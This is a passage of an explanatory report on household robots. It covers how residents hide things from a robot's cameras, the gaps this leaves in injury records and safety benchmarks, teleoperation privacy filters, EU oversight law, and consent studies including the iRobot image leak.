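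The number of uses is better known for surgical robots than for home robots. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, against an estimated 1.75 million operations. The later review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports that the rate of injury or death stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007. The total includes operations in which nothing went wrong, and patients under anaesthetic can't block the robot's camera. But the rate counts only reported injuries and deaths, so any that go unreported make it too low. For home robots, there is no public figure for either the number of sessions or the rate of under-reporting.

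### Company logs and news reports

A company's own log should hold more incidents than any other source, because the robot is there when they happen. KTVU reported that Tau's supervisors and support staff can look at footage after a complaint or when a safety problem comes up. A review therefore happens only if someone complains or the operator sees the problem. Disabling the microphones protects private conversations, but it also means an operator wouldn't hear a cry from the next room, one of the few signs of an accident out of view.

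The company also decides for itself what counts as something going wrong, and KTVU lists no regulator among the people who can access the footage.

Public databases depend on what journalists cover. The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news articles and uses AI to write the summaries and explain the classifications. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which one plausibly could. It classifies its entries on NEO and Shift's free cleaning as hazards. Both record privacy worries, the first prompted by a product launch and the second by an unusual business offer. A woman's cracked rib is unlikely to make the news, so it is unlikely to enter the database.

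The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, also relies heavily on news reports, which anyone can submit. It probably overrepresents filmed events too. In June 2026, a video of a humanoid robot accidentally kicking a child in the chest prompted Ulanoff (2026) to argue, in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, that such robots should be kept away from children until they are safe. If the same kick had happened in a bedroom with the cameras covered, there would have been no video and probably no news report to submit.

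Official robot statistics come mostly from workplaces. South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, and 355 of them happened in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. Most of the country's industrial robots are in factories, which explains much of that share. Factories also have witnesses and an employer who keeps accident records, both of which a home may lack.

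### The American hospital sample

The United States has an injury record that doesn't depend on robots, companies or journalists. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that deals with dangerous household products, has run the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) since 1972. NEISS collects cases from roughly 70 of the country's more than 5,000 hospital emergency departments, and 14 states have no participating department, according to CPSC (2026). The agency weights each case to estimate national totals.

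*Modernization or Misstep?* (Griffin, 2026) describes how an injury becomes an incident record. Emergency staff write up the injury in the patient's medical record. A hospital coordinator then reads all of that day's records, picks out the ones that qualify, gives each a product code and writes a short account of what happened. An investigator sometimes interviews the patient later, but *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (KFF Health News) reports that this happens in under 1% of cases. In nearly all cases, then, anything the patient didn't tell emergency staff remains missing from the incident record.

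The product code is another obstacle. CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023) has one code for all vacuum cleaners and none for robots among its household appliances. The agency dropped many products in 1983 because they caused few injuries, and it gave hoverboards and powered skateboards their own code in 2020. If the woman in the corridor mentions only the fall, the coordinator will probably choose the code for floors. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors accounted for 3.1 million injuries in 2024, according to the National Safety Council, and a few hundred falls over robots would not stand out among them. If she does mention the robot, a researcher could at least find the word "robot" in the written account.

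The small number of home robots also makes their injuries hard to detect in national data. NEISS's public website gives no national estimate below 1,200 injuries or based on fewer than 20 cases, because CPSC considers such estimates unstable. Even if all 10,000 NEOs that customers reserved were already in American homes, about one in eight would have to cause a hospital-treated injury within a year for an estimate to appear.

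Hiding is therefore a minor reason for the lack of home-robot injuries in NEISS today. The main reasons are that there are few home robots and NEISS has no product code for them. Hiding would matter more if there were millions of robots and a suitable code, because the record would then look complete even though hidden injuries were missing.

Some exclusions also cover things people keep private. According to KFF Health News, hospitals should not report injuries caused by alcohol, illegal drugs or medical devices, or adults' suicide attempts. Injuries from a care robot sold as a medical device could therefore fall outside the system. A separate programme collected data on all injuries at some of the hospitals, whether or not a product was involved, until it shut down in 2025.

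CPSC plans to replace the system by early 2027. The replacement, NEISS-R, would draw on 100 hospitals in all 50 states and raise the number of records from about 400,000 to roughly 2 million a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026). Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports that a contractor's software would filter electronic health records in place of the coordinators, whose work still yields tens of thousands of errors a year. More hospitals would make rare injuries easier to find. But KFF Health News warns that hospital staff may no longer learn which details the agency needs. The software can't identify a robot-related injury if nobody recorded the robot.

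The plan has also led hospitals to withhold data, for much the same reason families do. The contractor asked for patients' names and addresses, which the old system's manual told hospitals to leave out. Mass General Brigham in Boston refused, citing patient privacy. The agency has since confirmed that participation is voluntary, so the new sample may lack the hospitals most protective of patients' privacy. Patients who hear that a contractor holds their records may also tell the nurse less, though nobody has measured that.

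When CPSC introduced a new sample of hospitals in 2024, it ran the old and new samples together for 12 months so that it could adjust the older figures to match. Each sample had 77 hospitals, and 69 were in both. A robot maker could similarly test a new privacy setting by giving it to half its customers first. If recorded incidents fell only in those homes, the company would know not to attribute the drop to a safer robot, unless the setting had also changed how people used the robot.

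### What companies have to report

American law requires robot makers to report only some injuries. Under Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This duty clearly applies to NEO, which 1X sells to households. Whether it applies to Tau is less obvious, because Tau's customers book a cleaning and never own the robot.

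The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires a manufacturer that learns of a death or serious injury caused by its product to notify the national authorities without undue delay. The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. For AI built into regulated products, the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. On either timetable, home robots in this category are not yet covered.

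The American reporting duty and the EU's product-safety reporting duty both start when the company learns of a problem, so a fall that the household hides triggers neither. A near miss usually wouldn't trigger them even if the company knew about it. A maker whose operators watch every session will learn of more accidents, and so have more to report, than one whose customers keep the cameras off. Regulators who compared the two by the number of reports would penalise the first maker for monitoring its robots more closely.

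### From injury reports to robot safety tests

Google DeepMind uses NEISS injury reports to test whether the AI models that control robots recognise danger. For the first version of the test, ASIMOV, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn the reports into short situations with instructions (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). In one, a 68-year-old woman is about to stand on a chair to reach the top shelf of her closet, and the instruction tells her to stand on the very edge of the chair. The model being tested has to judge whether the instruction is undesirable.

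The second version came six months later, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025). Its 319 written scenarios and 287 short artificial videos were produced from 2023 hospital accounts. It also has 164 images that test whether a model stays within a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it can lift. Jindal and colleagues argued against waiting to learn from accidents caused by robots, because there are few of them and each may hurt someone.

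One of their scenarios began with a real three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, estimate its severity, and determine whether telling the grandmother would help. This hazard stays in the test even if a family puts its pills away before the robot arrives. Hospitals in NEISS report every poisoning of a child under five, whether or not a consumer product was involved, according to CPSC's *NEISS Overview Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). This is good evidence against the claim that hiding must leave robot makers ignorant of household dangers.

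The protection is weaker for accidents that people don't take to hospital or don't describe honestly. If the 319 written scenarios came from a record like the one in the worked example, about 22 would concern private settings instead of about 128, so a model could do badly on bathroom scenarios and still get a good score.

Sermanet and colleagues weighted their questions by recorded injury statistics, so accidents missing from the records would also be underrepresented in their test. Jindal and colleagues instead rebalanced the accounts by diagnosis, so that common injuries didn't crowd out rare ones. Rebalancing works if the missing accidents have their own diagnosis, as poisoning does. But hips broken in the shower and on the stairs share a diagnosis, so if shower falls go unrecorded, adding hip fractures would mostly add falls on the stairs.

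Hospital accounts also describe what people have done with chairs, knives and lawnmowers, and contain very little about injuries that only a robot could cause. Designers can make up examples of some of these injuries. Sermanet and colleagues had an AI model add dangers, such as a small child beside the robot, to ordinary pictures from robots and head-mounted cameras, but a person or a model still had to think of each danger first.

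*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July. It instead tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. A model that does these things well may need fewer examples of each hazard, because it can stop when it is uncertain. But a corridor where several people have tripped looks like any other corridor, and a model with no record of those falls has little to make it uncertain there.

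### The case for continuous recording

Defenders of the open home can reply that a robot's cameras add far more to the record than hiding removes. If only five of the 100 incidents in the worked example would have sent anyone to hospital, a company log of 58 incidents is more than eleven times as long as the hospital's list. The log also includes near misses, such as a hot pan that the robot almost dropped on someone's foot. Hospitals never hear of these, but engineers can use them to fix the cause before anyone gets hurt. About three-quarters of the surgical-robot reports described malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths, which suggests how much a record can gain when professionals are watching.

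People may also want a robot to see some accidents, which could be why the Indiana participants felt slightly more comfortable about dancing while a device was in the house. Someone who lives alone has good reason to leave the hall cameras on at night in case they fall. The 10% recording rate in the example could therefore be much too low for falls, even if it is about right for accidents during sex.

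Once a robot has recorded an accident, someone still has to find it among thousands of hours of ordinary cleaning. The obvious tool is an AI model that watches video. Jindal and colleagues found that two leading models of September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, were 27% and 40% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in written scenarios. Newer models are probably better. A company also has to be willing to look, even though finding more accidents gives it more to report and exposes it to more lawsuits.

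Fifty-four well-documented kitchen accidents will help engineers make kitchens safer, even if the family hides its bathroom from the robot. But the same log, which leaves out accidents in the hidden bathroom, is a bad guide to whether kitchens or bathrooms need attention first. Nobody appears to have measured how many falls or near misses a home robot records that would otherwise go unreported, so the amount of information gained from the robot is as uncertain as the amount lost to hiding.

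### Estimating what is missing

Comparing two incomplete lists can help estimate how many items are missing from both. Suppose two people proofread the same page without consulting each other. If the second finds half of the errors that the first found, she has probably found about half of all the errors on the page. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. The estimated total is the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the number of items on both.

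Suppose the first list is the company's 58 incidents. A university then surveys the same households in confidence and learns of half of all incidents. Its list has 30 ordinary incidents and 20 private ones, and 29 of the 50 are also on the company's list. The estimated total is 58 × 50 / 29 = 100, which is correct even though the company's list is badly skewed, because households told the university about ordinary and private incidents at the same rate.

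Now suppose people are just as reluctant to report private incidents to the university, which learns of half of the ordinary incidents but only 10% of the private ones. Its list has 34 incidents, and on average 27.4 of them are also on the company's list. The estimated total drops to about 72. The two lists agree well because people hid the same incidents from both, so their agreement doesn't show that the records are complete.

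Lists that cover opposite kinds of accident make the estimate too high instead. If a hospital saw 10% of the ordinary incidents and 50% of the private ones, perhaps because bathroom falls are worse, the estimate would be about 204, more than twice the true number.

Making a separate estimate for each setting would solve both problems in principle. But for the shy households, the company and the university would each have four private incidents, with an average of 0.4 in common. Usually there would be no overlap, and the formula would divide by zero. If some accidents are so embarrassing that people never tell anyone, comparing lists will not reveal them.

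A third source that people can't easily control would help. CPSC keeps files of death certificates and in-depth investigations alongside NEISS, and families can rarely conceal a death, though they may conceal the robot's part in it. For lesser injuries, a researcher must first establish that a fall in the company's log is the same one in the hospital's list. The old NEISS leaves out names, birthdates and addresses, so the researcher would have to guess from the date, the patient's age and a line or two of description. The contractor for NEISS-R would hold the names, at least for a while, which would make matching far more reliable but would also give injured people another reason not to mention the robot.

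## Can people supervise a robot whose view of the home is incomplete?

A supervisor who sees an accident coming may be able to stop it. A home robot's supervisor could be a resident in the room, a remote operator, or someone inside or outside the company who checks the recordings later. Each relies on a different view of the home, so hiding things from the robot affects them differently.

### Who is watching, and what they need to see

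A resident may know about things the robot's cameras can't see. A woman who has put her pill bottles in a drawer can stop the robot when it reaches for the handle, but only if she is in the room, sees what it is about to do and has a way to stop it within reach. Tau's rule that an adult stays home during a visit doesn't guarantee any of this, since the adult may be on the phone in the study. Residents also hide things from each other, and a mother who doesn't know that her son's friend is asleep on his floor can't warn anyone.

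Remote operators see only what the cameras pick up and the software passes on. They need to recognise objects, judge distances, notice anyone close enough to be hit and know which areas are off-limits. The picture also has to arrive quickly enough for them to act on it.

Someone who reviews a recording after an accident can help prevent another by changing the software or withdrawing the robot. Reviewers need footage from before and after the accident, the commands that the operator or the policy sent, and a record of anything removed from the picture. Without a record of what was removed, a reviewer who sees the robot swerve for no visible reason can't tell whether the policy failed or a privacy filter covered a toddler the robot was avoiding.

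### Driving a robot through filtered video

In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) studied how much detail an operator can lose. They first asked 50 people, recruited by email at the University of Washington, what would concern them about a remotely operated robot at home. Privacy came up in 44% of the answers and harm to people or property in 36%. These concerns conflict because hiding details from the operator to protect privacy may make accidents more likely.

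Text reveals much of what people most wanted to keep private, such as the details on a bank statement, so the researchers chose filters that make text illegible. One blurred the picture and another reduced it to outlines. A third merged neighbouring pixels of similar colour into flat patches, and a fourth also shifted the colours to make familiar packaging harder to recognise. In a second survey, 47 people rated how well the filters hid nine household objects. They rated the colour-shifted patches as more private than blur or outlines for every object.

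Eighteen people then operated a PR2, a two-armed research robot, from behind a barrier. They had four minutes to pick up three objects from a table and put them in a box, and they repeated the job with three different views:

- a clean view with nothing removed
- an obscured view, with colour-shifted patches, everything beyond a certain distance blacked out, and a colourless 3D image of the objects on the table
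- a box view, which showed each object only as a plain box

After each attempt, they took a quiz on what had been in front of the robot, such as medication or political literature. They then had another turn in which their only job was to snoop for the quiz answers.

Operators put about as many objects in the box with the obscured view as with the clean one. They rated the obscured view 0.67 points harder to use but 2.06 points more private. When they snooped with the clean view, they pushed objects around to read the labels, and their quiz scores doubled. With the obscured view, snooping didn't raise their scores significantly. The box view was hard to use at first, but operators improved a lot with practice.

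The experiment shows that an operator can move objects around a table without reading the labels or seeing the rest of the room, but not that this is safe. Butler and colleagues pointed out the three objects beforehand, so the operators didn't have to identify them. With only eighteen people moving three objects each, a moderate drop in performance could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also didn't count accidental damage, and blacking out everything beyond the table would hide a toddler walking up to it.

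Butler and colleagues altered the whole picture because software in 2015 couldn't reliably pick out sensitive objects. Current vision models can recognise a bank letter, so a newer filter could cover the letter and leave the rest of the counter sharp, which might be better for both privacy and safety. But today's operators do whole chores across several rooms, so the experiment would be worth repeating on a robot like NEO, with full glasses on the table and a count of how many the robot knocks to the floor.

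### An apartment with no sign of children

In *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues, 2015), 30 people drove a small wheeled robot through an apartment they had never seen. They pretended to work for a cleaning agency that was preparing a quote. They had a list of 12 cleaning supplies, six of which were in the apartment, and ticked the ones they found.

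For half of the drivers, the researchers hid signs that children lived in or visited the apartment. They did this by hand to avoid faults in filtering software. They took away the toys and a stroller, hung a black sheet over the bedroom doorway and swapped the family photographs for blurred prints. These changes were similar to how a household might prepare for a robot's visit.

| | Signs of children visible | Signs of children hidden |
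|---|---|---|
| Supplies found, out of 6 | 5.13 | 5.33 |
| Supplies ticked by mistake | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Agreement that children regularly visit, from 1 to 5 | 3.86 | 2.13 |

Hiding the signs didn't noticeably affect the search, but drivers in both groups found nearly everything, so the test was too easy to reveal a small drop in performance. Only one of the 15 drivers in the altered apartment thought children visited regularly, explaining that the place was really clean, with no family pictures or toys around.

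Hubers and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one for someone taking an inventory. But it would be a serious loss for a safety supervisor, because the fact the family hid, that children visit, was also the most useful one for safety. One of the supplies in the kitchen was a bottle of floor cleaner, and an operator who thinks no children visit has no reason to put it on a high shelf.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that the method of hiding matters. The researchers recruited 140 people online to watch clips a robot had filmed in an office, with parts of the picture altered. When black squares covered two laptops, some viewers worked out that laptops were underneath. When the researchers painted them out with matching background, no viewer mentioned that anything was missing. In another clip, they painted out a cardboard box in a hallway and asked viewers directly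 what they could see there, and nobody reported seeing anything.

They therefore recommend painting out anything whose existence a household wants to keep secret. But a visible black square is safer for a supervisor, as it is for a robot in training, because it gives them a reason to slow down or ask.

### A friend or a stranger at the controls

How people feel about being seen through a robot depends heavily on who is looking. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues, 2019) reports four online studies of 41 to 65 people each. Participants read a short text about the person controlling a robot, then watched animated videos of the robot in a home.

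In the first study, participants watched the same video of a robot opening a refrigerator, looking inside and closing it. Some read that their sister was operating the robot to see their remodelled kitchen. Others read that the operator was a home appraiser they had spoken to once by phone. The appraiser group was less comfortable, by about 0.85 of a standard deviation, and felt more strongly that they should be at home while the robot was operating.

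The fourth study measured privacy directly. A guest who couldn't come to a party logged into the robot. The guest was either a close friend or someone the participant had met that day. The robot stared at the participant, looked in a desk drawer, picked up a family photograph and saw a messy bedroom with underwear in it. Participants worried more about the stranger than the friend on all four privacy measures. After setting aside the other factors in the analysis, the choice of operator accounted for 44% to 65% of the variation in these measures. Looking in the desk drawer bothered participants most, and their concern about the stranger showed no sign of decreasing over the four videos.

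Participants' trust in the operator explained at most a quarter of the variation in their worries, so a company probably can't solve the problem just by vetting its operators. Assigning each family the same operator every time might help more, because the family would gradually get to know that person, but the studies didn't test this.

People don't always prefer to be seen by someone they know. Participants in the Helsinki study, who lived with cameras for a year, put friends among the people they least wanted to see the footage. Someone might rather have a pregnancy test seen by a stranger in another city than by their own sister.

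### When watching leads to hiding

If strangers make people uneasy and uneasy people hide more, then a company that adds human supervisors may leave them with less to see. Rueben and colleagues found evidence that strangers make people uneasy, and the Indiana party experiment showed that some people hide things from a person watching through a device. Neither study tested whether unease about a stranger leads people to hide more. The closest Rueben and colleagues came was asking whether participants would have cleaned the bedroom first. They combined the answers with others about embarrassment, and the combined score was higher for the stranger.

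A simple model shows when the loop would defeat its purpose. Suppose supervisors watch a share *w* of the robot's working time, and households respond by hiding a share *kw* of the hazards in the home. The supervisors then see this share of all hazards:

*w*(1 − *kw*)

No study has measured *k*, the share of hazards that households would hide if they were watched all the time. If *k* is 0.3, watching half the time reveals about 43% of hazards and watching all the time reveals 70%, so more supervision is worth having. If *k* is 0.8, watching half the time reveals 30% and watching all the time reveals only 20%. In this model, extra watching can reveal fewer hazards only if *k* is above 0.5.

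Hiding may not increase so steadily, because a family that can't tell when someone is watching may hide everything as soon as it knows someone could be. In that case, the first minute of supervision does all the harm, and the company could watch the whole visit without adding to it.

The loop also matters less for objects than for people. The supervisor can't see pills in a drawer, but the robot can't vacuum them up there, whereas a teenager behind a closed door can still walk out. Participants also felt a greater need to be at home when a stranger was in control, so the resident, who has a better view, may take over some of the supervision that the operator can't provide.

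A company could test all this without new equipment. It could tell half of its customers that the same named operator will come every time, and tell the other half that whichever operator is free will come. It could then compare how many rooms each group marks as off-limits and how many things each group puts away.

### A figure on the floor

Suppose an operator sees a blurred shape on the living-room floor. It could be a five-year-old playing under a blanket or a grandfather who has fallen. The operator has to decide whether to carry on, look more closely or call for help.

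In *Automated Video-Based Fall Detection*, Edgcomb (2014) tested how well people recognise falls in altered video. The analysis covers 328 students, who each watched 18 silent one-minute clips of a man in a living room, as if their grandfather had asked them to watch for falls. The man fell in a third of the clips and was already on the floor in another third. In the rest, he did ordinary things such as sweeping or napping on the couch. The table applies the students' success rates to 1,000 hypothetical clips, ten of which contain a fall.

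| What the viewer sees | Falls caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Private enough, according to the students? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 9.8 | 20 | Generally not |
| Blurred person | 9.8 | 40 | Generally not |
| Silhouette | 9.7 | 30 | Generally not |
| Solid oval over the person | 9.5 | 139 | Yes, for 88% |
| Solid box over the person | 6.4 | 158 | Yes, for 96% |

The false-alarm figures are rough estimates, because the clips without a new fall included those in which the man had fallen earlier. Blurring reduced safety very little but also added little privacy, since viewers could still see what the man was doing. The oval was a better compromise, partly because it sometimes failed to cover his head and arms. One participant found these glimpses useful for judging whether he was hurt.

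The man in the clips was a 26-year-old actor, and no children appeared. The students also knew they were looking for falls, which were far more common in the clips than in real life. An operator in the middle of wiping a counter would probably do worse.

A depth camera, which records the distance to each surface instead of its colour, might suit this case better than blur. It would show whether the figure was moving and how long it was, which is enough to tell most five-year-olds from most adults. It wouldn't show blood or a face in pain, and its outlines would still reveal that two people were having sex. An operator couldn't use it to tell bleach from dish soap, so the robot would still need an ordinary camera for its chores.

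With an emergency override, the operator normally sees the oval and can remove it if someone may be hurt. False alarms then reduce people's privacy. If the operator removed the oval at every alarm in the example, they would check on nine or ten real falls but also expose people 139 times when no one had fallen. Asking "Are you all right?" through the robot's loudspeaker first would avoid most of these needless exposures, since a child can sit up or wave even if the operator can't hear an answer. Asking might take ten seconds, which matters little after most falls but is too long if a child is reaching for a hot pan.

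Many people seem open to such an arrangement. In the second survey by Butler and colleagues, 59% would show operators clearer pictures under some conditions, such as keeping certain objects hidden or having the operator ask permission. Only 19% said yes without conditions, and 16% said no. An unconscious person can't give permission, so the household would have to agree to the override in advance. The company would also need a reviewer to check that operators weren't inventing emergencies.

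An oval, a spoken question and an override would probably be enough for the figure by the sofa, but they don't help if the person has fallen behind a closed door.

### Watching only the robot

Defenders of hiding can reply that a supervisor needs to see only the robot's actions and immediate surroundings, so the household could hide everything else without making the robot less safe.

To prevent a collision, an operator must be able to see an obstacle from at least as far away as the gap between it and the robot will shrink before the robot stops. Suppose the video delay and the operator's reaction together take one second, ignoring braking distance. If the robot is moving at half a metre per second, the operator must see a chair in its path from at least half a metre away. If a toddler is running towards the robot at two metres per second, the distance rises to two and a half metres. A toddler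 who bursts through a door one metre away would reach the robot in 0.4 seconds, before the operator could react. A sensor on the robot that stops it within a tenth of a second would need to detect the toddler from only 25 centimetres away.

The reply therefore holds fairly well for collisions, because the robot's own sensors have to prevent the fastest ones anyway. An operator who knew that a toddler was in the next room could still slow the robot down near the door. But a note from the parents would give the same warning as a camera in that room, if they remembered to write it.

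The reply fails when the harm depends on something outside the picture or happens after the robot has moved on, because a close-up of the robot would still show a chore done well. The robot may mop a hallway an hour before someone with a bad hip comes out of an off-limits bedroom. It may leave floor cleaner on a low shelf while the children are out for the day. It may shut the balcony door on a man who went outside to keep the robot from hearing his phone call.

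### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it. This duty doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed the delay in 2025, and it is now law. Most of the technical standards that would spell out the requirements are still in development.

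Housework isn't one of the listed uses, so a cleaning robot would have to qualify as a regulated product, typically because its AI is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of "safety component" in July. The AI must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI meant solely for assistance, automation or convenience doesn't count. Software that only folds laundry would be excluded, while software that detects people and stops the robot's arm would probably be included. Newer robots may use one model for both jobs, in which case the model's purpose isn't solely convenience.

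The same regulation also stopped most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add them to the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but it excludes many household appliances, and it isn't settled whether a humanoid that washes dishes is a machine or an appliance. As of December 2026, the AI Act's oversight duty therefore doesn't cover any home robot, and it may never apply directly to one that counts as machinery.

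## Can better consent reduce hiding or make the gaps visible?

The terms a household accepts largely determine what engineers and supervisors can see of the home, and usually only one person accepts them. For example, a father buys the robot and taps "agree", and its cameras then record his partner, his daughter, her friends and their cleaner.

Better consent terms might reduce hiding, because people who trust the settings have less reason to put things in drawers. If people kept hiding just as much, engineers could at least see from marked gaps in the data that something was missing. Research on consent for home robots has mostly recorded what people want, not whether they hide less once they get it.

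### One signature for a whole household

The father's agreement is a poor substitute for the others' consent. His partner may never have read the terms, and his daughter can't easily judge what it means for a company to keep a video indefinitely. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna et al., 2023) explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be specific, informed, unambiguous and freely given. The cleaner's consent might not be freely given, because the father pays her.

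Objecting later doesn't fully solve this, because Tau can't remove a visit from a trained model. Suppose the daughter turns eighteen and objects to video of herself at fourteen. The company can delete the file if her father asks, but the robots will keep whatever they learned from it. A policy for wiping counters probably retains very little about her. Still, she had no say in the recording and can't reverse its use.

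### What the Roomba testers signed

Between 2019 and 2022, iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, collected pictures and video from test robots in the homes of employees and paid testers. In a 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in some of the pictures, then shared at least 15 of them in social media groups where they discussed their work. One picture showed a minor and another showed a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review first reported this in December 2022. Its follow-up article, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), is based on interviews with nearly a dozen testers and copies of what they had signed.

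iRobot replied that it had a consent agreement for every picture. The main agreement ran to about 1,300 words and let the company use video for machine learning and object detection. It didn't mention that people would look at the pictures and label them. iRobot's spokesman said that tests of that kind had their own specific terms, but the testers' copies contained nothing explicit about it.

These testers were better informed than most buyers would be. Greg, an engineer who had tested about 50 products, expected people to check the occasional difficult picture and was surprised by how much they looked at. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, understood that people would tag the videos and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly, but he objected to the security that let a contractor copy the pictures out. Clearer wording would have helped Greg decide what to keep out of view, but Igor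 already understood the terms and still couldn't have foreseen the leak.

The agreement also made testers responsible for hiding things from the robot. According to iRobot, it encouraged them to remove anything they considered sensitive from the robot's surroundings, "including children". If all the testers had complied, iRobot would have trained its robots on images without children. When testers left children in view, the robot recorded them and iRobot could cite the instruction. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told the magazine that nobody can control where children are at all times. He also objected that one signer had to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home".

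Outside checks had not caught the problem. Mozilla Foundation writes in *iRobot Roombas* that it put the company on its list of the best products for privacy year after year. A security firm it hired in 2022 found no issues with one Roomba model. But the leak happened after the pictures had left the home, where a test of the vacuum cleaner couldn't detect it. The case is in a public incident record, OECD's *Roomba Test Robot Captures Private Images, Leading to Global Privacy Breach* (2022), because someone passed the screenshots to journalists. iRobot said it had notified the people in the 15 pictures, while the testers who contacted the magazine had heard nothing.

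Fortune (2025) reported in December that iRobot had filed for bankruptcy and would be taken over by its main manufacturer, Picea Robotics of China. The sale was complete by late January, according to Demaitre's *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary* (2026). Android Authority reported in *What to expect next for your Roomba (and its data)* (2026) that a US-controlled spin-off called iRobot Safe will keep users' data. That may protect the data well, but nobody who signed in 2019 could have known who would own iRobot seven years later. Tau's licence to use its footage has no end date.

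Greg advised anyone considering a Roomba not to buy one. If others react as he did, the most cautious households will never appear in the data, and the maker will have no record of their absence.

### What households asked for

In *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people who live together to design a robot they could accept. Thirty-six people aged 3 to 67 came from 15 American households, two to four from each, to a laboratory furnished like a living room. There they met Temi, a mobile robot with a touchscreen, while a researcher openly controlled it. They marked on a floor plan of their own home where the robot could go, then suggested features for invented scenes. In one scene, a woman dictates a reminder about a surprise party while the robot rolls past with its microphones on.

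Almost every household wanted to limit where or when the robot could operate. Most people liked the idea of a separate profile for each user that no one else in the home could open, although the robot would have to recognise faces or voices to open the right one. About half of the households wanted to restrict what guests could do with the robot, and several people proposed a guest mode. Almost all wanted a physical safeguard, such as a lens cover, an off switch or removable storage. Several didn't believe that a smart speaker had stopped listening unless they unplugged it.

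All 15 households wanted a say in which recordings the robot kept, and many wanted to review or delete data before anyone used it for training. Most participants preferred to store recordings at home or on a server the manufacturer couldn't access. If these settings were on by default, manufacturers would receive almost no footage from customers who left them unchanged, and Tau couldn't run its present service.

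The participants also gave reasons why they might not use their own designs:

- **Effort.** One woman who thought about managing all that data said, "I don't want to be in charge of that." She would rather accept that the company had it.
- **Attachment.** The same woman expected to feel bad about turning the robot off, and ranked it between her pets and her family.
- **Conflict.** A mother suggested sending the robot to monitor her children's rooms. Her 11-year-old said she would tell it to turn off, and the mother began to wonder which of them should control the switch.
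- **Time.** One couple expected to get so used to the robot that they wouldn't notice it recording their financial papers.

Room limits also don't guarantee privacy, because a robot parked just outside a forbidden bedroom may still see and hear what happens inside. Some people disliked arranging their day around the robot's schedule, which one man compared to being "held hostage".

Each of the 15 households had one session of up to two hours with a robot that didn't live with them, and 14 included at least one adult with a four-year degree. The study is good evidence of what such people want at first, but it can't show which settings they would still use after a year.

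### How a robot can show that it isn't recording

A privacy setting reduces hiding only if people believe it works. In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to convince them. They first surveyed 90 people, who were more concerned about privacy when a robot could move and handle things more freely. Then 22 people in focus groups proposed 86 ways for a robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off. Of these, 33 physically block the sensor or connection, such as with a lens cover, while the other 53 only signal its state, such as with a light, a spoken message or crossed arms.

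The researchers then showed each of 1,720 people a written description of one method and asked them to rate it for privacy, trust, clarity and other qualities. Eight of the ten best-rated methods physically block something. A cover over the camera had the highest privacy rating, followed by detaching the microphone and unplugging its cable. People weren't impressed by robots that parked against a pillow to muffle their microphone or covered their ears with their hands. A robot that destroyed itself scored well for privacy and trust, but people found it by far the most disturbing.

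Most of the methods scored about equally well. Only about 20 people rated each one, and they often disagreed, so the exact ranking means little. The preference for physical blocking is more credible, because the households in the study by Li and colleagues also asked for physical blocking.

The methods people trust most suit an idle robot. Several focus-group participants pointed out that many of these methods are useless in the middle of a task, and a robot can't wash glasses with its only camera covered. While the robot works, the household has to rely on lights and messages, and therefore on the manufacturer's honesty. A lens cover does at least let the robot log when it was closed and opened, so engineers know when the gap in the data started and ended.

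### Leaving the choice to a language model

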